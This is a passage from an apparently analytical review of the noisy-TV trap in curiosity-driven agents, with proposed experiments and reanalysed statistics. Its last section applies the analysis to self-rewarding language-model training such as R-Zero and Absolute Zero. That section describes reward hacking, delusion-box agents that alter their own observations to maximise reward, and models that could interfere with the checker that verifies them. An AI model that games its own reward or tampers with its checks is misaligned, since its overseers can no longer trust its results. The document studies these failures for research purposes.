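Other researchers conclude that the division between randomness and missing knowledge depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most analyses treat as random but which becomes more predictable with full knowledge of the coin's physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about models that track additional hidden variables. *The frame problem in quantitative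 practice* (2026) calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining a model, "not a property of the world". It adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, about whether the model has the right variables and form. An agent that sees only the current screen of the black-and-white film faces this third kind of uncertainty.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a different objection. It proves that uncertainty can remain even when there is no randomness and the learner has unlimited data of the kind it normally collects, although a single observation of another kind would remove it. In the four-bit machine described earlier, for example, an agent that chose the staged option can never discover the fourth bit, however much more experience it collects. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on how the agent can collect data.

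To test the two positions, researchers could keep the television the same and change the agent. If the division between reducible and irreducible error is real and usable, estimates of the irreducible part should converge on one value as researchers enlarge the model, extend its memory or let it collect data in new ways. If the division depends on the model, the estimates should keep changing, and different televisions should trap different agents.

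Some prediction experiments already show that whether a sequence looks like noise can depend on the learner. Tao and colleagues found that transformers needed at least three layers to predict generators that used an unfamiliar number in place of 65,536, and performance fell sharply with fewer. The researchers note that it is generally unclear whether such thresholds arise because shallow networks cannot represent the solution or because training cannot find it. These networks also did not choose where to explore. If a two-layer agent stayed at a television while an otherwise identical three-layer agent learned to predict it and left, that would be direct evidence that the trap depends on the model.

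The model-dependent view seems more useful for a curious agent, because it reflects whether the agent can reduce its own errors with the experience and computation available. The definition based on the best possible predictor is more useful to designers deciding whether to give the agent a larger network, because a larger network could learn the jumbled film but no network could predict the static.

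## Experiments that would separate the causes

Most published tests compare one complete agent with another. If the two differ in their reward, their features and their training, a better result for one doesn't show which difference mattered. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* ends by calling for more work on why popular intrinsic rewards fail in random environments. That work requires experiments that change one part of the agent at a time.

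### What existing tests mix together

Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained policies with A2C in MiniGrid and with PPO in the video games. They had to limit the reward to a fixed range in MiniGrid but not in the games, and they suggest that PPO may compensate for occasionally misleading rewards. If so, some of the performance attributed to the reward was due to PPO. In MiniGrid, the prediction-error agent's world model also learned at a tenth of the rate set for the aleatoric mapping agent's. The researchers tuned each rival method separately with and without the television. This gives every method a fair chance, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have no experimenter to tune its settings to the noise there.

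Agents that watch the noise for the same number of steps could also lose different amounts of exploration, depending on the test. In MiniGrid, the action that switches on the noise does nothing else. In Mario and Space Invaders, it also sends a fixed command to the game, which continues behind the random picture. In Hou and colleagues' version of Mountain Car, it freezes the car.

Some tests, like the one in VizDoom, contain noise that can't trap the agent. *A target-driven visual navigation method based on intrinsic motivation exploration* describes a "noisy-TV" experiment in which a random image fills a quarter of the agent's view at every step, whatever the agent does, so a drop in performance doesn't show that the agent prefers the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues make a similar point about sticky actions, whose randomness doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The navigation study also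 averages its results over the five best settings or the five best performances. If half of ten runs got stuck, the trap wouldn't show up in an average over the best five.

Task scores can rise while an agent is stuck, as they did in Bank Heist. You also can't tell from a final score whether the agent visited the noise briefly, left after a long stay or never left.

*Curiosity-Critic* comes closest to isolating a cause. All its agents train the same kind of world model and differ only in their reward, and one of them receives the true noise level. Comparing that agent with the one that had to estimate the noise gives an idea of how much the estimation hurts performance. But the study deliberately leaves out ensembles and learned features, and it doesn't compare policy learners.

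### Five runs in Mountain Car

Hou and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment is too small a comparison to settle much. The agent observes the car's position and velocity and controls its engine. The researchers divided the possible combinations of position and velocity into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited during training. They replaced the game's usual reward with three reward points at random locations in each run. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control. Setting it above zero freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers.

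The table gives the percentage of bins visited, from five runs per method:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.50 ± 9.08 | 67.04 ± 14.60 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.22 ± 2.04 | 61.02 ± 5.03 |
| EDT | 82.16 ± 13.57 | 53.52 ± 10.53 |
| EME | 89.16 ± 3.40 | 32.46 ± 11.31 |
| Random network distillation | 45.50 ± 14.53 | 28.00 ± 10.10 |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.00 ± 12.31 | 13.20 ± 4.62 |
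| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.92 ± 5.13 | 12.80 ± 3.19 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, performs best under noise and loses least to it. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is 6.02 points. The paper doesn't define the ± figures in this table. If they are standard deviations, as in its Atari results, the standard error of the lead is

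√(14.60²/5 + 5.03²/5) ≈ 6.9 points

The lead is smaller than its standard error. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 points behind the ensemble to 24 points ahead.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experiment would need

7.85 × (14.60² + 5.03²) / 6.02² ≈ 52 runs of each method

If the ± figures are standard errors, the number rises to about 260.

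The claim that Learning Progress Monitoring loses less coverage to noise has better support. Noise reduced the ensemble's coverage by 30.2 points and Learning Progress Monitoring's by 9.5, a difference of 20.7 points, or about 2.6 times its standard error. But 14.7 of those points come from the ensemble's lead in the version without noise, where four methods covered more than Learning Progress Monitoring did. A method that explored equally badly in both versions would show no loss, so a small loss is impressive only if coverage is also good.

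The drop from 90.92 to 12.80 per cent with inverse-dynamics features is far too large to be chance. It fits the view that noise enters through the features, because noise the agent can switch on helps predict its actions, so the features may keep it. But EME, which doesn't predict inverse-dynamics features, also lost 57 points.

Freezing the car makes all of these losses harder to interpret. An agent that set the extra control at random, with no preference for noise, would switch the noise on about half the time and lose those steps. Hou and colleagues list no agent without curiosity, so we can't tell how much of a method's lost coverage comes from this and how much from attraction to the noise. Cumulative coverage also hides the timing. An agent that explored 61 per cent of the bins quickly and then kept the noise on would get the same score as one that took the whole run to explore as many.

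The aleatoric mapping agent, the most robust method in Mario, covered 13.2 per cent here. It had covered only 33 per cent without noise, so its settings or policy training may have limited its coverage more than the noise did.

### Replacing one part at a time

A better experiment would start with an ordinary curious agent and replace its parts with perfect ones. If a perfect part frees the agent from the television, the ordinary version of that part contributes to the trap. Each of the main explanations suggests a replacement:

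- **The reward and its estimate.** The experimenter calculates the exact information gain and gives it to the agent as its reward.
- **The features.** The agent receives the true state of the environment, without the picture on the screen.
- **The policy learner.** A planner chooses the best actions for whatever reward the agent has.

The environment must be small enough for these calculations. Suppose it has 12 cells, each with a fixed pattern of 12 black or white squares, and every pattern is equally likely. The first look at a cell gives 12 bits of information and later looks give none. There are only 4,096 combinations of seen and unseen cells, so a computer can find the best plan. To give the agent more to learn, one cell gets a new pattern every 1,000 steps, and a light shows which cell changed. Otherwise, an agent could learn everything else and then watch television without missing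 anything, which would not be a failure of exploration.

Replacing a learned prediction error with exact information gain changes both what the agent seeks and how accurately that quantity is measured. The experiment therefore needs four rewards: learned surprisal, exact surprisal, learned information gain and exact information gain. If an agent rewarded for exact surprisal stays at the television, poor estimation can't be the reason.

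To plan with a learned reward, the planner needs the rewards the agent would earn in places it has not visited. The experimenter can measure these by copying the simulator, trying each action in the copy and recording the reward without training the agent on the result. The planner then recalculates its route after every step. It is perfect only for the exact rewards, because it can calculate in advance how they will shrink. With a learned reward, it has to treat the current values as fixed.

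Replacing one part of the ordinary agent is not enough to separate the causes, because two faults may interact. If the reward and the policy training would each trap the agent on their own, repairing only one leaves it trapped. By contrast, surprisal attracts an agent to static only if the features contain the static, so repairing either the reward or the features is enough. If each repair works on its own, the experiment doesn't show that either the reward or the features is the real cause. Researchers could tell the two apart with a source of randomness like the corrupted score in Mastermind, where changing the features would not be enough.

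For these reasons, the experiment should include every combination of the four rewards, two kinds of features and two ways to choose actions, which makes 16 agents. Each agent would face four environments: one with no noise, one with a noisy screen in a fixed place, one with a remote control, and one with a pseudo-random screen whose pictures follow a fixed rule. With 50 runs of each agent in each environment, about the number needed judging by the Mountain Car figures, the total is 3,200 runs, which is a lot for Atari but practical for a small grid.

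### What each explanation predicts

During each run, the researchers should record four things:

- **Time at the source**, compared with that of an agent that acts at random.
- **Model error on the learnable parts**, measured on a fixed set of examples that the agent doesn't train on.
- **Time to escape**, counted from the agent's first long stay at the source.
- **The mean and variance of the reward**, both at the source and at the best place still to explore.

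These measurements would let each explanation fail in its own way:

| What is at fault | What should free the agent | What else to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | Information gain in place of surprisal | Surprisal keeps the agent at the source for the whole run | Agents stay just as long when their reward is exact information gain |
| The estimate | Exact information gain in place of an estimate | The agent leaves eventually, but later if there are more pictures | The exact value does not shorten the stay |
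| The features | The true state without the picture | Inverse-dynamics features fail with a remote control but not with a fixed screen | The agent stays although its features contain no trace of the picture |
| Policy training | A planner with the same reward | The agent stays after the reward at the source has fallen below the reward elsewhere | The planner stays as long as the trained policy does |

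Nobody needs an experiment to show that surprisal can make a television the best choice, since that follows from the arithmetic. The open question is whether this accounts for what trained agents do, and a planner gives a precise standard for judging them. Take an agent rewarded for surprisal, with γ = 0.99 and a television worth 1 bit per step. A new 12-bit pattern appears ten steps away. Staying in front of the television is worth 100 bits. If the television is fixed, the agent must walk ten steps to the pattern and ten steps back, and the trip is worth

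12 × 0.99⁹ + 100 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 92.8 bits

so it should stay. With a remote control, it can start watching again as soon as it reaches the pattern, and the trip is worth

12 × 0.99⁹ + 100 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 101.4 bits

so it should go. If a trained agent with a remote control ignored the pattern, the reward alone would not explain it.

Two further tests would separate the effect of the reward's size from the effect of its variance. In the first, the television shows two equally likely pictures, and the agent has already learned to assign each a probability of one half. Each picture then has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit, so the reward never fluctuates. If the agent still stays, noise in the reward can't be the cause. In the second, the screen is blank, but the experimenter adds random amounts that average zero to the reward whenever the agent stands in front of it. There is nothing to predict, so if the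 agent still stays, the cause must be how its policy responds to fluctuating rewards.

The pseudo-random screen tests whether true randomness matters. Researchers would need one rule that the agent's network can learn and another that it can't. If the trap depends on what the learner can predict, the second rule should keep the agent watching just as static does. Exact information gain is a less useful replacement here because it would run out too soon for the network, as with the short rule earlier.

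### Permanent and temporary capture

The reward and estimation explanations differ on whether an agent still watching the television when training ends would eventually leave with more training. The length of the run therefore matters as much as the choice of agent.

Varying the number of pictures would test whether slow estimation is the cause. Under the earlier formula for a television with K pictures, the information gain falls to 0.01 bits after about 650 viewings if K is 10, 7,100 if K is 100 and 72,000 if K is 1,000. An agent that follows a good estimate of information gain should take roughly ten times as long to leave each time the number of pictures grows tenfold. An agent rewarded for surprisal should stay at any of these televisions, because even ten equally likely pictures give 3.3 bits per viewing. If the time to leave didn't depend on the number of pictures, slow estimation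 would be a poor explanation.

Researchers can also predict whether the agent will escape without waiting for it to do so. They can make it watch the television for a fixed time and record how its reward changes. Once the agent has seen each picture several times, the exact information gain roughly halves whenever the number of viewings doubles. If the agent's reward keeps halving this way, it will eventually fall below the reward for any new place. That won't happen if the reward levels off, as it could with an ensemble whose models never stop adjusting. If the reward has fallen below the alternatives but the agent returns to the television once it is free to choose, its policy has not yet adjusted to the lower reward.

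Some runs will end before the agent leaves the source. Averaging only the runs in which the agent escapes would underestimate how long agents stay, so researchers should report the share of agents still at the source at each point in time. Even a long experiment can't prove that capture is permanent. If none of 50 agents escapes, the true chance of escaping during the experiment could still be almost 6 per cent.

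### A random region for people

An experiment on people also centres on the difference between lasting and fading attraction. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, asked whether a random region distracts people as it does curious agents. In the same group's earlier experiment, *Novelty is not surprise*, 12 participants searched for a goal among 10 states, in an environment that the later paper describes as deterministic. A purely random region that people can enter and leave resembles a television more closely than that environment or the noisy sequences that Poli and colleagues used.

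The environment had 61 states, each shown as an image on a computer screen. Three were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. In every other state, the participant clicked on one of three disks to move to another image. Six states formed a path to the goals, and two were traps that led back to the start of the path. The remaining 50 states made up the random region. One disk in the fourth state on the path led to a random image from this region. In the random region, one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to another random image.

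Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, but the path led to the same one every time, except for a chance of about one in 100 million of reaching another. The researchers varied the value of this goal. Of the 57 participants left after six were excluded, 21 had a goal worth 2 francs, 19 had one worth 3, and 17 had one worth 4. People with the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking for a better one, unlike those with the 4-franc goal.

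During their first search for the goal, participants learned to avoid the traps but spent more and more time in the random region. Its share of their steps rose by 7 to 20 percentage points from the first half of the search to the second. Later, participants with a less valuable goal searched for longer and spent more of that time in the random region. Some participants who had found the 4-franc goal also kept going back to the random region.

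In the 2-franc group, the searches did not get noticeably shorter from the second round to the fifth. The data were 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one. This is moderate evidence from 21 people over four rounds, so a slow decline remains possible.

Poor knowledge of the environment doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. When participants drew the connections between images afterwards, 30 of the 57 got the entire path from the traps to the last state before the goal right, and at least 75 per cent got each individual link right.

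To identify what attracted people, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four versions of a reinforcement learning model to their choices. Three had an intrinsic reward, for novelty, surprise or information gain, and the fourth had none. They fitted each version to two-thirds of the participants and used it to predict the choices of the rest. Novelty gave the best predictions for most participants, in all three groups, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40 per cent of individual choices in the first round and more than 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

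Novelty in this model is the negative logarithm of a state's share of all visits. Suppose a participant has spent 50 steps in the random region and 50 in the eight other states. A typical random image has had 1 per cent of the visits, for a novelty of 6.6 bits, and a typical state outside the region has had 6.25 per cent, for a novelty of 4 bits. Even someone who never left the region would get an average of at least 5.6 bits there if the visits were evenly spread over its 50 images. This novelty doesn't fade with experience, unlike a count bonus, which shrinks with every visit.

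The choice of information-gain measure also matters. Modirshanechi and colleagues measured how much an observation changes the forecast of the next state. If the forecast is based on simple frequencies, this change averages about (K − 1)/(2n²) nats after n tries of an action with K possible results. The information gained about the underlying odds is n times larger, about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. For 50 results and 200 tries, the two values are about 0.0009 and 0.18 bits. They expect their conclusions to hold for any measure of information gain that falls to zero with experience. But measures that shrink at such different rates could make different predictions over five rounds, so the result counts more clearly against seeking changes in the forecast than against seeking information about the odds.

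The participants may also have been searching more for money than out of curiosity. The 2-franc group knew that better goals existed, and a region full of unfamiliar images was a reasonable place to look for them. The 4-franc group provides a cleaner test of curiosity, but the researchers excluded three of its original 20 members for taking more than three times the group's average number of actions in the later rounds. They treated this as a sign of inattention, though these three may have been the ones most attracted to the random region. Reporting the results with and without them would show how much the exclusions matter.

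Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that their models, which have up to 27 adjustable parameters, may be better at summarising the data than at describing how people think. The models reproduce the results, but this was checked after they were fitted to the data. *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, a 2023 conference poster by the same group (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues), is more useful here because it includes predictions made before the data, from 500 simulated agents of each type. It compares these predictions with the behaviour of 21 people. The number of participants and the strength of the evidence match those of the later 2-franc group, so the poster appears to be an early report on the same people, not a separate confirmation.

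The design would transfer well to artificial agents. It has a random region that the agent can always leave by a known route, a measure of whether the agent knows the way to the goal, and a task reward that the experimenter can vary. Researchers could also run thousands of rounds and replace parts of the agent that they can only infer in people.

### What small environments cannot show

An experiment in a small grid can prove that one faulty part is enough to trap an agent, but it can't show how often that fault is responsible in a large environment. Ensembles resisted the television in MiniGrid but failed in Mario, so a ranking from a simple environment may not hold in a complex one.

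Networks that process video may treat new static as familiar or keep treating it as new, depending on how they generalise, and they can lose their ability to learn during a long run. These problems barely arise in a grid. A grid can also make exploration too easy, as it did in the *Curiosity-Critic* experiment, where random moves succeeded.

Researchers can use some of the replacements in video games too. They can read the game's true state from its memory and have a planner try out actions in copies of the game. Because they add the television, they know when it is on and can set the intrinsic reward to zero during that time. If an agent still kept switching on the television without that reward, the most likely cause would be its policy training.

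Nobody can calculate exact information gain for a large network learning from pixels, but researchers could improve the estimate in steps. For example, they could add models to an ensemble or train them for longer on the same data, and check whether the agent leaves sooner as the estimate improves. If it did, the poor estimate would be at least part of the cause. A negative result in the game would be inconclusive, because the estimate might still be too poor.

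## What the failure means for systems that reward themselves

An agent stuck at a television collects reward without learning anything useful, which is a form of reward hacking. The same can happen to any system that computes its own reward, including a language model that writes its own exam questions or marks its own answers. Self-generated rewards, such as those for wrong predictions or confident answers, are especially vulnerable because training changes the predictions or answers used to compute them. A game score, by contrast, means the same thing however well the player predicts the game.

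A learner that rewards itself can fail by continually finding things it can't predict, as it does when watching a television that shows random images. It can also fail in the opposite way, by arranging to encounter only what it can already predict.

### An agent that edits its own observations

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies ideal agents that have a "delusion box", a device that can change their observations. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's reply, and the agent observes only the result.

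| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal contained in its observations | Sets the signal to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early observations that show its goal achieved | Displays those observations if that is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces the world with a predictable sequence |
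| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it rules out | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent needs to be confident enough that the box exists. Call this probability P, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent averages r without the box. Using the box earns at least P per step. Ignoring it earns at most 1 − P(1 − r), even if a world without a box would always give the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

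P > 1 / (2 − r)

With r = ½, it needs to be two-thirds sure. The goal-seeking agent needs much less certainty, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the real goal is ten steps away and the box can fake it in three, a probability of 1/128 is enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns little from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it returns to the real world. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the most suitable basis for general artificial intelligence.

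Their environments are deterministic programs, which rules out a noisy TV. In such environments, they argue, even an agent rewarded for each failed prediction couldn't use the box to maximise its reward. If the box had a source of random numbers, it would work like a noisy TV with a remote control, and that agent would keep using it. Their knowledge-seeking agent would have the same weakness, because it chooses actions that make its observations as unpredictable as possible. The later version by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter doesn't treat noise as information.

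*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends another remedy: defining an agent's goals over its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that knows it has programmed the delusion box would then conclude that the world hasn't changed and gain nothing. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The remedy is less helpful for curiosity, because a prediction-error reward measures how wrong the model is.

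### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

Some methods for training language models resemble the prediction-seeking agent. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes. To improve its reasoning, developers often give it questions with known answers and reward correct replies. Known answers are scarce, so researchers have tried rewards based on the model's own output. Intuitor rewards a model for confidence in what it writes, and TTRL rewards each answer that matches the model's most common answer to the same question.

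Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 60 per cent of the time and one other answer 40 per cent of the time. Out of 100 questions, the favourite is right on 70 and the other answer is right on the remaining 30. The model's accuracy is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 per cent

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its majority answer pushes the probability of that answer towards 100 per cent on every question, which raises accuracy to 70 per cent. This improvement comes from consistency, since the model receives no outside information. On 30 questions, however, it goes from sometimes right to always wrong.

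A language model rewarded for agreeing with itself could earn the maximum reward by answering "0" to every question. It would not need a delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, because it writes the answers it is rewarded for predicting. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing two earlier studies, that long training on self-generated rewards often ends in sudden and complete collapse.

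### Questions that split the solver

A model that writes its own questions needs a way to choose good ones. *LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) shows that under most existing training methods, a model learns nothing from questions it always fails or always solves. Many of these methods compare the reward for each answer with the average reward for several answers to the same question, so if every answer gets the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce.

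Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore reward a question-setter when a solver is uncertain. The two start as copies of the same language model and train in turns:

1. The Challenger writes maths questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
2. The most common answer becomes the question's label. If a share p of the ten answers match it, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions similar to others in the batch.
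3. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The Solver trains on these questions, with a reward for matching the label.

The Challenger's reward favours disagreement and the Solver's favours agreement, so the system could fail in both ways.

The Challenger's reward doesn't distinguish between questions the Solver is ready to learn and questions that give it an unreliable training signal. The Solver might answer two kinds of question correctly half the time, with wrong answers that are all different on one kind and all the same on the other, perhaps because the question has two plausible readings. Both kinds earn the Challenger an average of about 0.75 before the penalty, and both pass the filter 89 per cent of the time. But the label is almost always right when the wrong answers differ, and right only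 half the time when they agree.

Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a bound. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the Solver's current policy from the best one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a fixed training setting. This bound is largest at p = ½. But the best policy is the one that earns the most reward for matching the labels. If the question is how an unseen coin landed, training could change the Solver greatly by making it always answer "heads", without teaching it anything.

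*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on R-Zero to train a model that uses tools on images. It similarly objects that the uncertainty reward "captures only how confused the solver is", not whether a problem would improve the solver's use of its tools.

### What happened to R-Zero

The reward worked well at first. In three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters improved its average on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. It reached only 45.0 with questions from an untrained Challenger, so rewarding uncertainty helped. Training on human-labelled questions instead gave an average of 50.6, only 0.7 points higher than training with the reward.

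The labels got worse from round to round. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each round, and its answers matched 79 per cent of the labels in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. With Google's Gemini as the judge, the match was lower but also fell each round, from 71 per cent to 56, 49 and, in a fourth round, 42 per cent.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions. The scores are consistent with this, since the Solver from the first round scored 59 per cent on that round's questions and 47 per cent on the third round's. But ambiguous questions would produce the same pattern, because the judge may choose one reading and the Solver the other. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check whether the questions were well posed.

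The 4-billion-parameter model's maths average fell by 2.6 points in the fourth round, and smaller models started to decline sooner. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, when 71 per cent of its labels were right. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49 per cent of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause of the decline, and they suggest that a model trained only on its own output loses diversity or amplifies its biases. However, a larger model may tolerate more wrong labels, so the comparison doesn't rule them out as the main cause.

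They also tried using one model for both roles. Its performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33 per cent of its labels were right. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

### When a program supplies the answer

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves programming puzzles, and a Python interpreter provides an outside check by running the programs to determine the right answers. Depending on the type of puzzle, the model has to predict the output from a program and its input, find an input that gives a known output, or reconstruct a program from examples.

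The proposer's reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if all of them succeed or all fail. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the most reward to the hardest puzzles the model ever solves. A puzzle solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one solved half the time.

A program that tossed a coin would be a television. To exclude such programs, the system runs each one twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. A coin-tossing program still passes half the time, and the solver then guesses the recorded output about half the time, for a reward of about 0.5. But a program that fails the check earns −1, so the average is

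½ × 0.5 − ½ × 1 = −0.25

The check is imperfect, but it is good enough to discourage coin tosses.

Checking that a program gives the same output every time can't exclude deterministic programs that look random to the solver. Suppose a program applies rule 30, the cellular automaton described earlier, 48 times to a row of cells and reports one cell. It always passes the check, and the interpreter always computes the right answer, but this doesn't guarantee that the solver can learn to find that answer. A solver that can't work through the updates has to guess, and the proposer gets a reward of about 0.5 for every new row.

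This trap does not seem to have stopped the system from learning. Without any human-written questions, a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved its average on maths and programming benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in maths, which it had not trained on.

### Rewarding a teacher for the student's progress

Sundaram and colleagues compared a reward for moderate difficulty with a reward for learning progress. Their system, SOAR, starts with maths problems that a 3-billion-parameter model could not solve in 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the teacher, writes 64 questions with answers. Another copy, the student, trains on them for ten steps and then tries a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's accuracy on those problems, which the teacher never sees.

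Measuring the student's progress on hard problems separate from the teacher's questions avoids the flaw that made one-step learning progress a poor reward in the *Curiosity-Critic* grid. A student that only memorised the teacher's questions would do no better on the hard problems, so the teacher would get no reward.

The progress reward worked. Students trained on the hard problems alone solved 9.6 per cent of held-out hard problems from one collection in at least one of 32 attempts. Adding the best questions from SOAR raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while using four times as much computation on the hard problems alone raised it by 2.8. Questions from teachers rewarded for moderate difficulty helped less on this collection, and one in three of those teachers produced questions that led to little or no progress on any of the test sets.

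That single failure is weak evidence. The study evaluated eight progress-rewarded teachers, four on each of two collections, and three difficulty-rewarded ones. If all eleven were equally likely to fail, a single failure would be a difficulty-rewarded teacher 27 per cent of the time. The loss of variety is stronger evidence. On a measure of the number of distinct ideas in a set of 128 questions, the untrained model scored 34.9, the progress-rewarded teachers 32.0 and 34.7, and the difficulty-rewarded teachers 10.8.

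Wrong answers can't explain the difference, because only 32.8 per cent of SOAR's best questions had a fully correct answer, compared with 55 per cent for the difficulty-rewarded teachers. Rewarding progress reduced ambiguity compared with the untrained model, as you would expect from the comparison with the noisy TV. But the difficulty-rewarded teachers' clearest fault was repetition, which can occur without any noise.

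A progress reward is also coarse and takes a lot of computation. With 64 test problems, one extra correct answer changes the reward by 1.6 percentage points, so Sundaram and colleagues average the results of several students trained in parallel.

How designers measure progress also matters. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutoring models on the learning gains of a simulated student, and found that whether this reward favours teaching over telling depends on how learning is measured. For example, if the test let the student repeat what the tutor had just said, the tutor could earn the reward by giving away the answer. The paper calls learning gain the right objective but not sufficient on its own.

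### Curiosity bonuses for text

Designers could also reward a language model directly for producing surprising text, but the model could easily exploit this by choosing tokens uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token would then have a surprisal of 15.6 bits. The model would generate the randomness itself, so it wouldn't need an external source such as a noisy television.

R-Zero's penalty for similar questions is closer to a practical novelty bonus. Removing it lowered the average maths score from 49.1 to 45.8. The penalty compares wording, so a Challenger could avoid some of it by rephrasing the same problem. It also covers only the current batch, much as an episodic bonus doesn't count earlier episodes.

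Elmoznino and colleagues derived more principled rewards from a sequence model's predictions. In their tests, they used these rewards to train a separate policy to choose experiments, so the results don't show how such rewards would work when a language model learns from its own text.

### How far the comparison holds

The randomness in R-Zero's votes comes from sampling the Solver's answers, so changing how the Solver chooses them can remove it. An agent can't remove a television's static this way, because the static comes from the environment. If the Solver always chose its most probable token, it would give the same answer ten times to any question, including the one about the coin, and the Challenger would earn no reward.

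Training can also remove this randomness. Once the Solver has learned to always answer "heads", the coin question stops earning a reward, whereas a real coin stays unpredictable however long an agent watches it. With rule 30, the outside check keeps the Solver's agreement with itself from determining the correct answer. The proposer then earns a reward for as long as the solver varies its guesses. If the solver always answered "1", it would be right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt at a given row, and the proposer would earn zero either way.

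The agent in the corridor example stayed at the television because the discounted reward for watching added up over many steps. A Challenger sets questions, so it doesn't have to travel and can write a different question each time. Whether it favors an ambiguous question over a useful one therefore depends only on their immediate rewards.

The comparison does hold over many rounds. The corridor runs out of new cells while the television keeps showing something new. Similarly, a useful type of question loses its reward as the Solver masters it, while ambiguous questions keep theirs for as long as the Challenger can write new ones that the Solver doesn't answer consistently. If nothing else distinguishes the two types, training should shift the Challenger towards ambiguous questions. The falling label accuracy in R-Zero is consistent with such a shift but doesn't prove it.

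### Does an outside check solve the problem?

There is a good case that outside verification makes this a minor problem. An interpreter supplies correct labels, so a model can't earn reward for matching its own mistakes. Developers can also test the model on independent benchmarks and stop when its scores fall, as R-Zero's did in the fourth round. They can then keep the best version, so the decline wastes only computation.

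Verified self-play has also spread to more realistic work. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained a model to repair software using verified tasks chosen with the help of a teacher model. On 688 tasks, it solved 208 after training, compared with 195 before and 192 for a weak teacher. The trained model solved 25 tasks that neither original model had solved, so it must also have lost at least 12 that it could solve before. The net gain of 13 tasks is small, at most about 2.1 times its standard error.

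An outside check doesn't guarantee better results either. Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with Absolute Zero on four models, and R-Zero had the higher maths average on all of them, despite its unreliable labels. R-Zero had an advantage because it trained on maths questions, while Absolute Zero trained on programs. Huang and colleagues also took the scores after three rounds, just before the 4-billion-parameter model started to decline.

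A check is reliable only to the extent that the system being checked cannot interfere with it. Zhao and colleagues ban packages that might let a proposed program damage the Python environment. A program that could change how the interpreter checked answers would be a delusion box. Even a secure interpreter checks only the answer, not the reasoning behind it, and Zhao and colleagues report that one model occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning during training.

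Many tasks have no such check. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on objectively correct answers and is difficult to apply to creative writing or dialogue. Researchers are nevertheless extending self-play to such tasks. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. A judge that is a language model can be uncertain or wrong, and if it trains alongside the other models, they can learn its mistakes.

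Some of these tasks can be partly checked. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human questions into the Solver's training. It also describes a system that bases its questions and answers on a large document collection. These methods keep the questions closer to material that people wrote for a purpose, but they don't show whether a new question is worth learning from. SOAR measures that directly, using hard problems with known answers. To do the same for essays or research plans, someone would first have to decide what counts as progress.
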